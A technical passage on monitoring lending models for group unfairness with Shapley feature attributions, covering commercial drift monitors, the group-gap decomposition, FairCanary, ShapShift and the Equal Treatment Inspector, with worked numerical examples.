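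Because attributions add up to the prediction, the lender can sum those of related features and monitor the total. Google Cloud recommends this and gives the example of a credit model in which a user can combine the columns "grade", "sub_grade" and "purpose" into a single loan attribution. Summing also gives a single attribution for a feature that consists of many numbers, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that encodes a text or category). It avoids some false alarms too, because if retraining moves weight from one location column to another that carries the same information, the attribution of each column changes sharply but the total stays about the same.

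The lender should add up each applicant's signed attributions for the location features before taking absolute values. If one applicant has attributions of −0.30 for postcode risk and +0.25 for local house prices, location changes the score by only −0.05. Taking absolute values first would give 0.55 and greatly overstate the effect of location.

The attributions of a cluster's features don't always sum to the attribution that the cluster would get as a single feature. If three features have an effect only when all three are present, each gets a Shapley value of one third of that effect, so the values for two of them sum to two thirds. If the lender merged those two into one feature before computing Shapley values, the merged feature would get half. The lender can use either method, but it should use the same one throughout.

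### What a zero attribution to the protected feature proves

Some models do include the protected feature, and it is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if the attribution to that feature is zero. Mougan and colleagues prove that this is right in one simple case. Suppose the model is linear, its features are statistically independent of each other, and the protected feature $Z$ takes at least two values in the data. Then these three statements are equivalent:

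- the attribution to $Z$ is zero for everyone
- the predictions are independent of $Z$
- the attributions of all features, taken together, are independent of $Z$

The proof uses the formula for linear models. If $Z$ is feature $i$, its attribution is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. Since $x_i$ varies between people, this can be zero for everyone only if the coefficient $\beta_i$ is zero. The predictions then depend only on the other features, which are independent of $Z$ by assumption. Conversely, if $\beta_i$ is not zero, the predictions vary with $Z$. Such a model therefore satisfies both demographic parity and equal treatment, in the sense of Mougan and colleagues, exactly when the attribution of $Z$ is zero for everyone.

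However, lenders don't have independent features. If every other feature were independent of race, the data would contain no proxies for race, which are the main way a model could discriminate without using race directly.

Mougan and colleagues give a counterexample for dependent features. The feature $X_1$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and the protected feature is its square, $Z=X_1^2$. The model uses only $X_1$. To put numbers on it, let the score be $50+10X_1$:

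| $X_1$ | $Z$ | Score | Attribution to $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 30 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 70 | 0 |

People with $Z=1$ score 40 or 60, and people with $Z=4$ score 30 or 70. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 65, it approves half of the people with $Z=4$ and nobody with $Z=1$. The score depends on $Z$, but the attribution to $Z$ is zero for everyone.

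This holds for both variants of the Shapley value. The interventional variant ignores correlations between features and gives zero because the model doesn't use $Z$. The conditional variant takes correlations into account, and here it gives

$$\phi_Z=\frac{\beta_1}{2}\,E[X_1\mid Z=z]$$

This is also zero, because the two possible values of $X_1$ cancel out in each group. For the same reason, both groups have an average score of 50, so a chart of average scores would not reveal the problem either. The groups differ only in the spread of their scores. In a lending model, this could happen if one group had the same average income as the other but more very high and very low earners.

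The theorem also requires an attribution of zero for every applicant, which is a much stronger condition than an average of zero. Suppose a linear model deducts 10 points for being a woman, and half of the background sample are women. Every woman gets an attribution of −5 for sex, and every man gets +5. If half the applicants are women, the signed mean is 0 despite the penalty.

Because the model is fixed, those attributions remain −5 and +5 every month, whatever happens to the applicants' other features. If the share of women rises to 60 percent, the overall signed mean becomes −1 only because the mix has changed, and the mean absolute attribution stays at 5. So for a fixed linear model with a two-valued protected feature, the feature's own interventional attribution can't show that the model has become harsher on one group. It can if the model contains interactions. For example, if a model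 deducts points only from women who work part-time, women's average attribution for sex will fall as more of them take part-time jobs.

### How the two Shapley variants divide credit

The conditional variant can be used to track a protected feature that the model doesn't use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with US health survey data on 25,535 people. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the features being explained, its interventional attribution was zero, but the conditional variant gave it a nonzero attribution because BMI is correlated with features the model does use. The paper suggests that the same method could reveal a model's hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, and adds that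 simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

In the earlier lending case, group B's mean postcode risk rises to 1, but the overall mean stays at 0 because group A's falls slightly. The lender knows each applicant's group and includes it in the conditional calculation, although the model doesn't use it. The calculation can add group and postcode in either order. If it adds group first, learning that an applicant belongs to group B lowers the expected score by 0.40, and postcode then contributes nothing on average. If it adds postcode first, postcode receives the whole −0.40 and group contributes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −0.20 to each.

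| Method | Group B's mean attribution: postcode | Group B's mean attribution: group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −0.40 | 0 |
| Conditional, correlations from the time of release | −0.40 | 0 |
| Conditional, correlations from current applicants | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The middle row shows a problem for monitoring. At release, postcode risk had the same mean in both groups, so data from that time do not show that group B now has a higher postcode risk. If the lender holds these data fixed, as it should to keep attributions comparable, the conditional variant assigns no attribution to group. If the lender updates them, the link between group and postcode becomes visible, but postcode's own attribution appears to shrink from −0.40 to −0.20. Someone watching only the postcode line might think the penalty had halved, although the model and the applicants are the same in both rows.

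Correlation can also shift credit between features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, applied to a person whose value on each feature is 1, where the features are normally distributed with a mean of zero. If the features are independent, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3 under both the conditional and interventional variants. Sarpong and Commey note that the two variants agree only under independence. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.8, their conditional attributions become 2.4 and 2.6, while their interventional attributions stay at 2 and 3. A monitor that uses conditional attributions could therefore flag income because income had become more closely correlated with postcode.

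Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the lending platform LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by each type of attribution. They then set the top features to their average values one by one and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much more with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one gave credit to features that had little or no effect on the model. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit among correlated genes.

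The first test is more relevant for a monitor meant to find the input through which a gap is opening, which favours the interventional variant. This variant also takes far less computation. The conditional variant requires an estimate of how all the features depend on each other, and Chen and colleagues' method for linear models assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. Their estimates also converged more slowly when the correlations were strong.

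The interventional variant can combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 20 with 30 years in the same job. A flexible model may give these combinations strange scores, which then affect the attributions of real applicants.

### Amazon's ranking alarm

Commercial services have mainly offered attribution monitoring as a substitute for accuracy figures that arrive late. Google Cloud's examples are fraud detection, credit lending and online advertising, where the true outcome may be known only days, weeks or months after the prediction. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes the monitoring system in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, and presents a shift in attributions as a possible early sign of declining model quality. The system has a separate bias monitor, which computes fairness metrics from the model's inputs and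 outputs.

SageMaker's attribution monitor ranks the features by their overall attribution in the training data, does the same for live data, and compares the two rankings. It uses the normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure best known from evaluating search engines. Let $f_i$ be the feature in place $i$ of the training ranking, $f'_i$ the feature in place $i$ of the live ranking, and $a(f)$ the attribution of feature $f$ in the training data. Then

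$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{a(f'_i)}{\log_2(i+1)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{a(f_i)}{\log_2(i+1)}}$$

where $m$ is the number of features. If the rankings are the same, NDCG is 1. SageMaker sends an alert when it falls below 0.90.

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud business, illustrates the calculation with an imaginary college-admissions model:

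| Admissions criterion | At training | In live use |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The weights for first, second and third place are 1, 0.63 and 0.50. The training order gives 0.70 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 1.04. The live data reverses the order, which gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.70 × 0.50, or about 0.72. The ratio of the live score to the training score is 0.69, so SageMaker sends an alert.

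This works well when the ranking turns upside down, but a proxy can become much more influential without triggering it. Suppose a credit model has baseline attributions of 0.60 for income, 0.40 for debt and 0.02 for postcode. Income and debt stay the same while postcode rises:

| Postcode attribution | Ranking | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (baseline) | Income, debt, postcode | 1.00 | No |
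| 0.35 | Income, debt, postcode | 1.00 | No |
| 0.50 | Income, postcode, debt | 0.94 | No |
| 0.70 | Postcode, income, debt | 0.69 | Yes |

At 0.35, postcode has more than 17 times its original influence, but the score has not changed. At 0.50, postcode matters more than debt, and there is still no alert. The alert fires only once postcode has become the most important feature in the model.

This happens because live attributions affect NDCG only through the order of the features, so any change that preserves the order leaves the score at exactly 1. The formula also weights each feature by its attribution in the training data, where postcode had almost none. The drop in the last two rows comes from income and debt losing their places in the ranking. AWS chose this weighting to make the score more sensitive to the features that mattered most in training. Yet even if income and debt swapped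 places, NDCG would be 0.91, which would not trigger an alert.

NDCG also depends only on overall averages. If two otherwise similar groups exchange addresses, as in an earlier example, the overall mix of applications stays the same and NDCG remains at 1, even though the model now gives one group lower scores. A lender could calculate NDCG separately for each group, but in a fixed model the proxy would still have to overtake other features in the ranking before NDCG changed.

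When an alert does go out, it doesn't identify the feature responsible. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the log entry has no feature field because the check covers the combined ranking, so the lender has to look through the full attribution report to find out whether postcode, income or something else moved. Comparing each feature's mean absolute attribution directly would avoid both problems, since it would show postcode rising by 0.33 in the second row.

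### Google's and Microsoft's alarms

Google's Vertex AI platform checks each feature separately, so its alerts identify the feature that triggered them. Users can set a threshold for each feature, and the default is 0.3. Google Cloud's instructions for attribution monitoring describe this threshold as a distance between the distribution of a feature's input values and its baseline. They give no separate default for attributions.

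Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists the Jensen-Shannon divergence as the distance measure for numerical data. Measured in bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the linear lending model, the postcode attribution is −0.4 times the postcode risk, so the divergence is the same for both.

A threshold of 0.3 is high for this purpose. The rise in postcode risk that cut group B's approval rate from 50 to 29 percent gives a distance of about 0.16 for group B alone and about 0.002 for all applicants together. A lender that kept the default threshold would receive no alert in either case.

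For categorical features, one of Google's measures is the largest change in any single category's share. If the model used the postcode itself as a categorical feature, this measure would reach 0.3 only if one postcode's share of all applications rose or fell by 30 percentage points, which is almost impossible in a city with hundreds of postcodes.

Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning monitors attributions with NDCG, the same ranking score Amazon uses, and requires training data as the reference. Microsoft still labels this monitoring a preview and does not recommend it for production use. The standard setup leaves it out, so users have to add it. Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* includes a sample configuration that adds it for a credit-default model, with an NDCG threshold of 0.9. The sample also monitors the applicant's sex, but only for missing or out-of-range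 values. Azure lists no built-in check that compares protected groups, although users can write their own.

### Current availability

Two of the three companies are winding these services down. Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features.

AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs users to open-source tools and lists attribution drift among the functions they cover, but it gives replacement instructions only for data quality, model quality and bias drift. None of the seven ready-made solutions in its table is listed as monitoring attribution drift. For bias drift, AWS recommends comparing selection rates and error rates between groups such as men and women.

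Google's attribution monitoring relies on Vertex Explainable AI to compute the attributions. Google Cloud deprecated that product on March 16, 2026 and will shut it down a year later, suggesting open-source packages such as SHAP instead. The newer version of Google's monitoring service, still in preview, lists attribution among the things it can track. Unless Google provides another source of attributions, this tracking will also stop working in March 2027. Users may also find the service under a different name, because Google moved Vertex AI into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* reported in April 2026.

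A lender can build the basic monitor without any of these services. The monitor needs SHAP, a stored background sample, a record of each applicant's group, and a program that compares the averages every week.

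## Splitting a gap between groups into feature contributions

Because attributions add up to the prediction, a lender can divide the gap in average scores between groups exactly among the features. A lender who charts each feature separately may see several lines move at once without knowing how much each feature adds to the gap.

### The group-gap identity

Write $\phi_0$ for the baseline. By efficiency, the score of applicant $i$ is the baseline plus that applicant's attributions:

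$$f(x_i)=\phi_0+\sum_j\phi_{ij}$$

Averaging both sides over the members of group A, doing the same for group B and subtracting gives

$$\bar f_A-\bar f_B=\sum_j\left(\bar\phi_{j,A}-\bar\phi_{j,B}\right)$$

The baseline cancels if both groups share one model and one background sample. If the lender instead explained each group's scores against a background sample from that group, the attributions in each group would sum to zero on average, and the gap would appear only in the difference between the two baselines.

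In a linear model, feature $j$ contributes $\beta_j$ times the difference between the groups' means for that feature to the gap in average scores. The lending model has coefficients of 0.5 for income, 0.3 for repayment history and −0.4 for postcode risk. Suppose group A's means are all 0, while group B has a mean income of −0.4, a mean repayment history of 0.5 and a mean postcode risk of 1. Group B's average score is 0.45 lower. Postcode risk adds 0.40 to this gap and income adds 0.20, while group B's better repayment history reduces it by 0.15.

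Interactions make the split less clear-cut. In the earlier model with two yes-or-no features, an applicant with both a steady job and a clean record scores 620, and one with only the job scores 540. Suppose everyone in group A has both and everyone in group B has only the job. The groups differ only in their payment records, but part of the 80-point gap can still go to the job:

| Background sample | Contribution of job | Contribution of record |
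|---|---|---|
| People with neither | 30 | 50 |
| One person of each kind | 15 | 65 |
| People with only the job | 0 | 80 |

A clean record raises the model's score more for someone with a job, and the Shapley value splits that extra increase between the record and job features unless everyone in the background sample also has a job. A feature can therefore contribute to a gap between two groups even if both have identical values for it.

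### Lundberg's loan simulations

Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, described this method in the 2020 SHAP tutorial that supplied the earlier "Brand X" example. In his simulated data, male and female applicants default equally often, so any gap in predicted risk must come from an error. He introduced errors that affected only women, retrained the model each time, and checked where the gap appeared.

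| Error in women's records | Women's average predicted risk | Features responsible |
|---|---|---|
| None | About the same as men's | None |
| Income too low | Higher | Reported income |
| Too few late payments | Lower | Late payments |
| Too few defaults and too short a job history | About the same as men's | Job history raises it, Brand X score lowers it |

In the last case, comparing average scores misses the two errors because they cancel out on average. A woman who has never shopped at Brand X still gets a worse credit score than she should, because her job history looks too short and nothing makes up for it.

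As in the earlier example, the split attributes the effect of a fault in the recorded defaults to the Brand X score. To recognise such cases, Lundberg suggests training another model, for diagnosis only, that includes sex as a feature. When he did this, the Brand X score's whole contribution moved to sex, while job history kept its own. He concluded that the Brand X contribution came from faulty default records and the job history contribution from a faulty input.

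That conclusion relies on knowing that men and women default equally often. In real data, a model with sex as an input would also assign to sex any true difference in default rates that the other features don't capture. Similarly, if women's incomes had really been lower, reported income would still have accounted for the gap. The SHAP tutorial notes that the split alone can't distinguish the two situations.

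### Repeating the split over time

To turn the split into a monitor, the lender repeats it for each time window $t$, with the model and background sample fixed. Let $g_j(t)$ be the difference between the groups' mean attributions for feature $j$ in that window. The change in the gap since release is then

$$\Delta\text{gap}=\sum_j\bigl[g_j(t)-g_j(0)\bigr]$$

Splitting the gap into feature contributions filters out changes that affect both groups' attributions equally. If a recession lowers everyone's income by half a standard deviation, the mean income attribution falls by 0.25 in both groups. Separate charts of each group's attributions would show a large drop, but income's contribution to the gap would stay the same.

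The lender can set an alarm on the total gap, on each contribution, or on both. An alarm on the total misses changes that offset each other, as in Lundberg's last case. Alarms on the contributions catch these changes, though the lender should first sum related features, as with any attribution monitor.

After retraining, the identity still holds in each window, but part of any change may come from the new model. *Delta-Audit* (2025) addresses that part by comparing how two versions of a model rely on their features.

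### FairCanary

*FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) presents a monitoring system built around the group-gap identity. The developer chooses which groups to compare and how large a gap should trigger an alert. The system stores each prediction with its attributions, regularly compares the groups' predictions, and sends alerts that list the features responsible for the gap.

Its measure, quantile demographic disparity (QDD), compares people of the same rank. The system sorts each group by score and cuts it into bins of equal size, so that with ten bins it compares the lowest-scoring tenth of women with the lowest-scoring tenth of men, and so on upwards. If $A_b$ and $B_b$ are the members of the two groups in bin $b$, then

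$$\text{QDD}_b=\frac{1}{|A_b|}\sum_{i\in A_b}f(x_i)-\frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{i\in B_b}f(x_i)$$

The contribution of feature $j$ is the same difference, with attributions in place of scores:

$$\text{QDDA}_{b,j}=\frac{1}{|A_b|}\sum_{i\in A_b}\phi_{ij}-\frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{i\in B_b}\phi_{ij}$$

By efficiency, the contributions in each bin add up to that bin's QDD. With a single bin, this is the identity above.

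Using several bins can reveal gaps that don't show up in averages. In the earlier counterexample by Mougan and colleagues, one group scores 40 or 60 and the other 30 or 70. Both average 50, so with one bin the disparity is 0. With two bins it is +10 in the lower half and −10 in the upper half, and all of it comes from $X_1$, the feature the model uses.

QDD also needs no cut-off. In a hypothetical example from Ghosh and colleagues, two groups both receive favourable decisions about 95 percent of the time at one cut-off, but at another the rates are 60 and 90 percent. Someone who checked only the first cut-off would miss this gap.

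### Why reusing attributions is cheaper

The main alternative is to compute Shapley values for the disparity itself. In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the distribution of the other's. They prove that this distance equals the gap in approval rates added up over all possible cut-offs. They argue that this suits lenders because developers often build a credit score before anyone has chosen a cut-off.

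To find each feature's share of the distance between two groups' scores, the analyst treats the features as players whose joint winnings are that distance. For every subset of features, the analyst works out what everyone's score would be if the model had access to only those features, then measures how far apart the two groups' scores are. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and the analyst has to repeat the work for every pair of groups. Six groups form 15 pairs. Sampling reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it.

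FairCanary computes attributions once per applicant. Splitting the gap between any two groups then only requires averaging the stored attributions within each group, so the same attributions can be used to compare applicants by sex, age, or any combination. Ghosh and colleagues say FairCanary is an order of magnitude faster than the method of Miroshnikov and colleagues, but they report no timings.

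The two methods can give different results. Suppose one feature raises every score in group A by 10 points relative to group B, and another lowers those scores by 10. FairCanary reports contributions of +10 and −10, while the Wasserstein version gives both features a Shapley value of 0. Each feature alone separates the groups by 10 points, but the two together leave no gap, so each adds 10 when it comes first and removes 10 when it comes second. Miroshnikov and colleagues also compute separate attributions for the parts of the gap that favour each group, which would show that both features have effects.

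### The salary case study

Ghosh and colleagues tested FairCanary on a made-up linear model that predicts the starting salaries of engineers. Every prediction starts at $50,000. A postgraduate degree adds $20,000, and so does one of the two job locations. One of the two types of engineer gets $10,000 more than the other. Each year of work adds $100, or $5,100 if the experience is relevant to the job.

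The model does not take sex as an input. The researchers generated 20,000 synthetic job seekers a day for three days, half of them women, with the same distribution of qualifications for both sexes. On day two, they simulated a software fault that recorded every woman as lacking a postgraduate degree.

The gap between women's and men's average predicted salaries was $156 on day one, −$8,677 on day two, and back in its normal range on day three. The method attributed most of the day-two gap to education. The researchers used one bin, so the study tests the split of the average gap but not the quantile part of the measure.

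The reported gap is more than twice what the set-up implies. The description says that 20 percent of job seekers have a postgraduate degree and that the degree adds $20,000, so erasing it for all women should lower their average by 0.20 × $20,000, or $4,000. Chance can't explain the difference, because with 10,000 people of each sex the contribution of education should stay within a few hundred dollars of −$4,000. Yet in *FairCanary*, the scale on the chart of feature contributions for day two runs down to −$8,000. The reported gap would fit if about 43 percent of job seekers had the degree. The chart of the gap over time doesn't resolve the discrepancy, since its labels stop at −$6,000, and the description doesn't explain it either. The direction of the gap and the role of education are as expected, but the dollar figure is unreliable.

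The researchers also asked whether two conventional measures would have caught the fault. Both compare the share of women whose predicted salary exceeds a cut-off with the share of men. The first is the difference between the shares, which triggers an alarm at 20 percentage points. The second is women's share divided by men's, which triggers an alarm below 0.80, following the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. The table gives both measures on day two and the shares they imply.

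| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Difference | Ratio | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 99% | 99% | 0.6 points | 0.99 | None |
| $100,000 | 54% | 45% | 8.3 points | 0.85 | None |
| $200,000 | 3% | 2% | 1.0 point | 0.66 | Ratio only |

The ratio detected the fault at one of three cut-offs and the difference at none, but this result depends heavily on where the alarm levels are set. At the $100,000 cut-off, the difference between the sexes jumped from under 1 point to 8.3 points in a day. With 10,000 people in each group, that jump is far too large to be chance, so a developer charting the difference daily would have noticed it. Ghosh and colleagues chose the 20-point level themselves, since no convention exists, and they don't say how large a QDD would have triggered their own alarm.

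In this case study, the alarm comes from comparing predictions for women and men, which doesn't require attributions. The attributions then help the developer trace the problem to the education field and from there to the faulty software.

That matters for choosing a remedy. FairCanary can also close the gap automatically by giving each member of the disadvantaged group the score of the person with the same rank in the other group. On day two, this would have raised predictions even for women who never had a postgraduate degree. Women with the degree would still have ranked too low among women. Repairing the software instead corrects each woman's prediction. US lenders may not be able to use the automatic correction, since Miroshnikov and colleagues write that US credit law rules out corrections that explicitly use group membership when making predictions.

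### Splitting gaps in approval and error rates

The group-gap identity applies to average scores, not to the decisions that affect people. In the lending example, a rise in group B's postcode risk lowers its average score by 0.40 and its approval rate from 50 to 29 percent. The score attributions add up to −0.40, but they don't split the 21-percentage-point fall in approvals among the features, because the number of people who fall below the cut-off depends on how many were just above it.

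In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) directly split the gap between groups' approval rates, or their error rates if the analyst has true outcomes, into feature contributions. They add features one at a time, record how each group's rate changes, and average the changes over the different orders in which features can be added. They tried this on census records of 48,842 people, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year from age, education, working hours and marital status.

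Their model recognised a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women. Converted to percentage points, the gap was about 24 points, and it divides as follows under two rules for sharing credit:

| Feature | Shapley value | Equal surplus value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +21.5 | +40.9 |
| Working hours | +14.1 | +10.9 |
| Education | +3.4 | −7.6 |
| Marital status | −14.8 | −20.1 |
| Total | 24.1 | 24.1 |

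The equal surplus value gives each feature the effect it has alone and divides the rest equally. Age and working hours widen the gap under both rules, and marital status narrows it. But age contributes almost twice as much under one rule as under the other, and education changes sign, though its contribution is not statistically significant under either. The model and the data determine the total gap, but its division among features also depends on the chosen rule.

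The split by group can help a lender choose a remedy. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues describe a case in which income raises approval rates for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing its role would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status instead helps men and hurts women, reducing its role would narrow the gap while raising women's approval rate. The two features could contribute equally to the gap, so the lender needs to see each group's average attribution as well as the difference.

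### Explaining a change in predictions with subgroups

The same algebra works if the two groups are January's and June's applicants, so the change in the average score equals the sum of the changes in mean attributions. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, treat comparisons between periods and between groups as one problem. Their example uses the model $xz+y+z$ and three data points in each period. Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both periods, but the average prediction falls from 8.7 to 7.7 because high values of $x$ no longer occur with high values of $z$.

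In such a case, the lender can know that $x$ and $z$ are responsible without knowing what happened to them. *SHAPSHIFT*, a 2026 paper by Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, attributes the change to subgroups of people instead. Its method, ShapShift, uses decision trees, which sort applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions. In a single tree, the average prediction can change only if the share of people answering yes to some question changes.

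Suppose a decision tree first splits applicants by whether they have a job. It predicts a 20 percent chance of repayment for those without one. For those with a job, it predicts 50 percent if they earn less than $50,000 and 90 percent otherwise. Between January and June, the share of applicants with a job falls from 80 to 60 percent, and the share of those with a job who earn less than $50,000 falls from 50 to 25 percent.

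| Share with a job | Low earners among them | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| January's | January's | 60% |
| June's | January's | 50% |
| January's | June's | 68% |
| June's | June's | 56% |

The average prediction falls by 4 points. Changing the share with a job lowers it by 10 points if this change is made first and by 12 if it is made second, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, −11. The same calculation gives +7 for the drop in low earners. A chart of average predictions would show only a small decline because these two large effects partly cancel.

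The method uses conditional shares, such as the share of low earners among applicants with a job, because it can change them one at a time. Each subgroup's share of all applicants must add up with the others to 100 percent, so changing one would require an arbitrary decision about which others to adjust.

Most credit models are not single trees. For a model made of many trees, ShapShift tries each tree, keeps the one that best explains the change, and reports the rest as "unexplained". For other models, it builds a substitute tree designed to keep the unexplained part small. For a neural network that predicts diabetes, this tree left 8.1 percent of the change unexplained, compared with 73 percent for an ordinary substitute tree.

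Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 changes between states and years in US census data. Explanations that used only seven conditional shares left an average of less than 6 percent unexplained for every type of model. They also reweighted the data to change one share at a time, and the resulting changes in the average prediction closely matched the Shapley values.

None of these tests compared protected groups or checked whether the method could find the source of a growing gap between them. A lender could try this by running ShapShift on each group separately, or by using the two groups in place of the two periods. However, a substitute tree may split on a feature that the model never uses if that feature correlates with one it does use, so a lender could wrongly conclude that its model relies on postcode.

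### Contributions, justification and causes

A large contribution doesn't show that a feature causes unfair treatment. In the earlier rail line example, postcode contributed the same amount to the gap before and after it stopped predicting default in group B. Ghosh and colleagues accept this limit. They regard disparities computed without true outcomes as approximations of actual discrimination, and recommend using QDD alongside measures that rely on outcomes.

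A lender may have legal or ethical reasons not to use a feature, even if accurate prediction justifies its effect. The split can inform that decision by showing how much of the gap the feature contributes. It doesn't show how the gap would change if the lender dropped the feature and retrained the model, because other proxies could take its place.

A contribution also does not identify a cause in the world. Bewley and colleagues applied ShapShift to a model that classifies breast tumours. The share of tumours the model predicted to be malignant was about 25 percentage points lower in cases reported after January 1989. ShapShift attributed most of the drop to a larger share of cases with low scores for a feature called normal nucleoli. The researchers ask whether the tumours themselves differed or whether clinics had changed whom they tested. The split is the same either way, and they note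 that answering the question would require a causal model of the disease and the clinics.

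## Testing whether attributions reveal group membership

The methods so far mostly compare groups' average attributions, one feature at a time. Two groups can have the same averages but differ in how much their attributions vary or how they combine across features. A more general method is to train a second model to predict each applicant's group from the attributions alone. If it predicts the group of new applicants better than chance, the attributions carry information about group membership.

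An example from Mougan and colleagues shows why the second model needs all the attributions at once. The score is the difference between two yes-or-no features, each of which is "yes" half the time. The two features always match in group A and never match in group B.

| Group | Answers | Attribution of first feature | Attribution of second feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, yes | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
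| A | No, no | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| B | Yes, no | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | No, yes | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

In both groups, each feature's attribution is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so a chart of either feature's attributions shows no difference between the groups. But the two attributions together always identify the group.

The attributions in this example violate equal treatment, the independence condition that Mougan and colleagues proposed. For two groups, the condition is that

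$$P(\phi\in C\mid G=a)=P(\phi\in C\mid G=b)$$

for every set $C$ of possible attribution lists $\phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_p)$. Because attributions add up to the prediction, a model that meets this condition also satisfies demographic parity.

### The Equal Treatment Inspector

Mougan and colleagues call their second model the Equal Treatment Inspector. A lender could use it as follows:

1. Set aside applicants whose group is known and whom the lending model did not train on, and divide them into two samples.
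2. Compute every applicant's attributions, leaving out the attribution of the protected feature if the model uses it.
3. Train the inspector on the first sample to predict group membership from the attributions.
4. Run the inspector on the second sample and measure how well it separates the groups.

The measure in the last step is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If $g$ is the inspector's estimate of the probability that someone belongs to group B, the AUC is the chance that a random member of group B gets a higher estimate than a random member of group A, with ties counting as half:

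$$\text{AUC}=P\bigl(g(\phi_B)>g(\phi_A)\bigr)+\tfrac12\,P\bigl(g(\phi_B)=g(\phi_A)\bigr)$$

Suppose two members of group B get estimates of 0.7 and 0.4, and two members of group A get 0.5 and 0.2. The member of group B has the higher estimate in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means the inspector separates the groups perfectly.

In the lending example, the groups are alike at release, so the AUC is 0.5. When group B's mean postcode risk rises to 1, a good inspector reaches an AUC of 0.76.

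AUC is a better measure than accuracy here because group B makes up only 10 percent of applicants. An inspector that always predicted "group A" would be right 90 percent of the time without using the attributions, but its AUC would be 0.5. In simulations, Mougan Navarro found that a test based on AUC detected real differences more often than one based on accuracy, especially when one group made up only 20 percent of the sample.

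If the attributions are independent of group membership, the inspector's estimates have the same distribution in both groups, whichever inspector the lender uses. If one member of each group is picked at random, either is then equally likely to have the higher estimate, so the AUC is 0.5. An AUC significantly above 0.5 is therefore evidence against equal treatment. Mougan and colleagues check for this with the Brunner–Munzel test, which compares the ranks of the two groups' estimates and does not require their distributions to have the same shape.

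An AUC of 0.5 does not prove equal treatment, because the inspector may be too simple to detect a difference between the groups. Mougan and colleagues mostly use logistic regression, which gives each attribution a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. In the yes-or-no example above, every choice of weights gives an AUC of 0.5, but a decision tree could separate the groups perfectly with two questions.

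The choice of inspector also affects the AUC. When Mougan and colleagues applied several inspectors to one model, a single decision tree reached an AUC of 0.63, a combination of many trees 0.79 and logistic regression 0.82. They recommend using the inspector with the highest AUC. A lender that follows this advice should choose the inspector using data that is not in the final test, since picking the best of several test results would exaggerate the AUC.

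### Finding the features responsible

If the inspector is linear, its coefficients can show which features reveal the group. Suppose the lending model is also linear, its features are independent of each other, and only postcode is related to group membership. With $G=1$ for group B and 0 for group A, fitting the inspector by least squares gives feature $j$ a coefficient of approximately

$$\psi_j\approx\frac{\text{Cov}(X_j,G)}{\beta_j\,\text{Var}(X_j)}$$

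where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient in the lending model. Income and repayment history have no covariance with group membership, so their coefficients in the inspector are about zero. Postcode gets a coefficient of about −0.21 in the lending example.

The formula also has an awkward consequence, because $\beta_j$ is in the denominator. If the lending model used postcode only a tenth as much, the inspector's coefficient for it would be ten times as large:

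| Postcode coefficient in lending model | Gap in average score | Inspector's postcode coefficient | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.21 | 0.76 |
| −0.04 | 0.04 | −2.1 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 0.50 |

The AUC is the same in the first two rows because rescaling an attribution does not change how well it separates the groups. The inspector therefore shows whether the attributions reveal the group, but not how much this affects anyone's score. To measure that effect, the lender can divide the gap in average scores among the features, as in the previous section.

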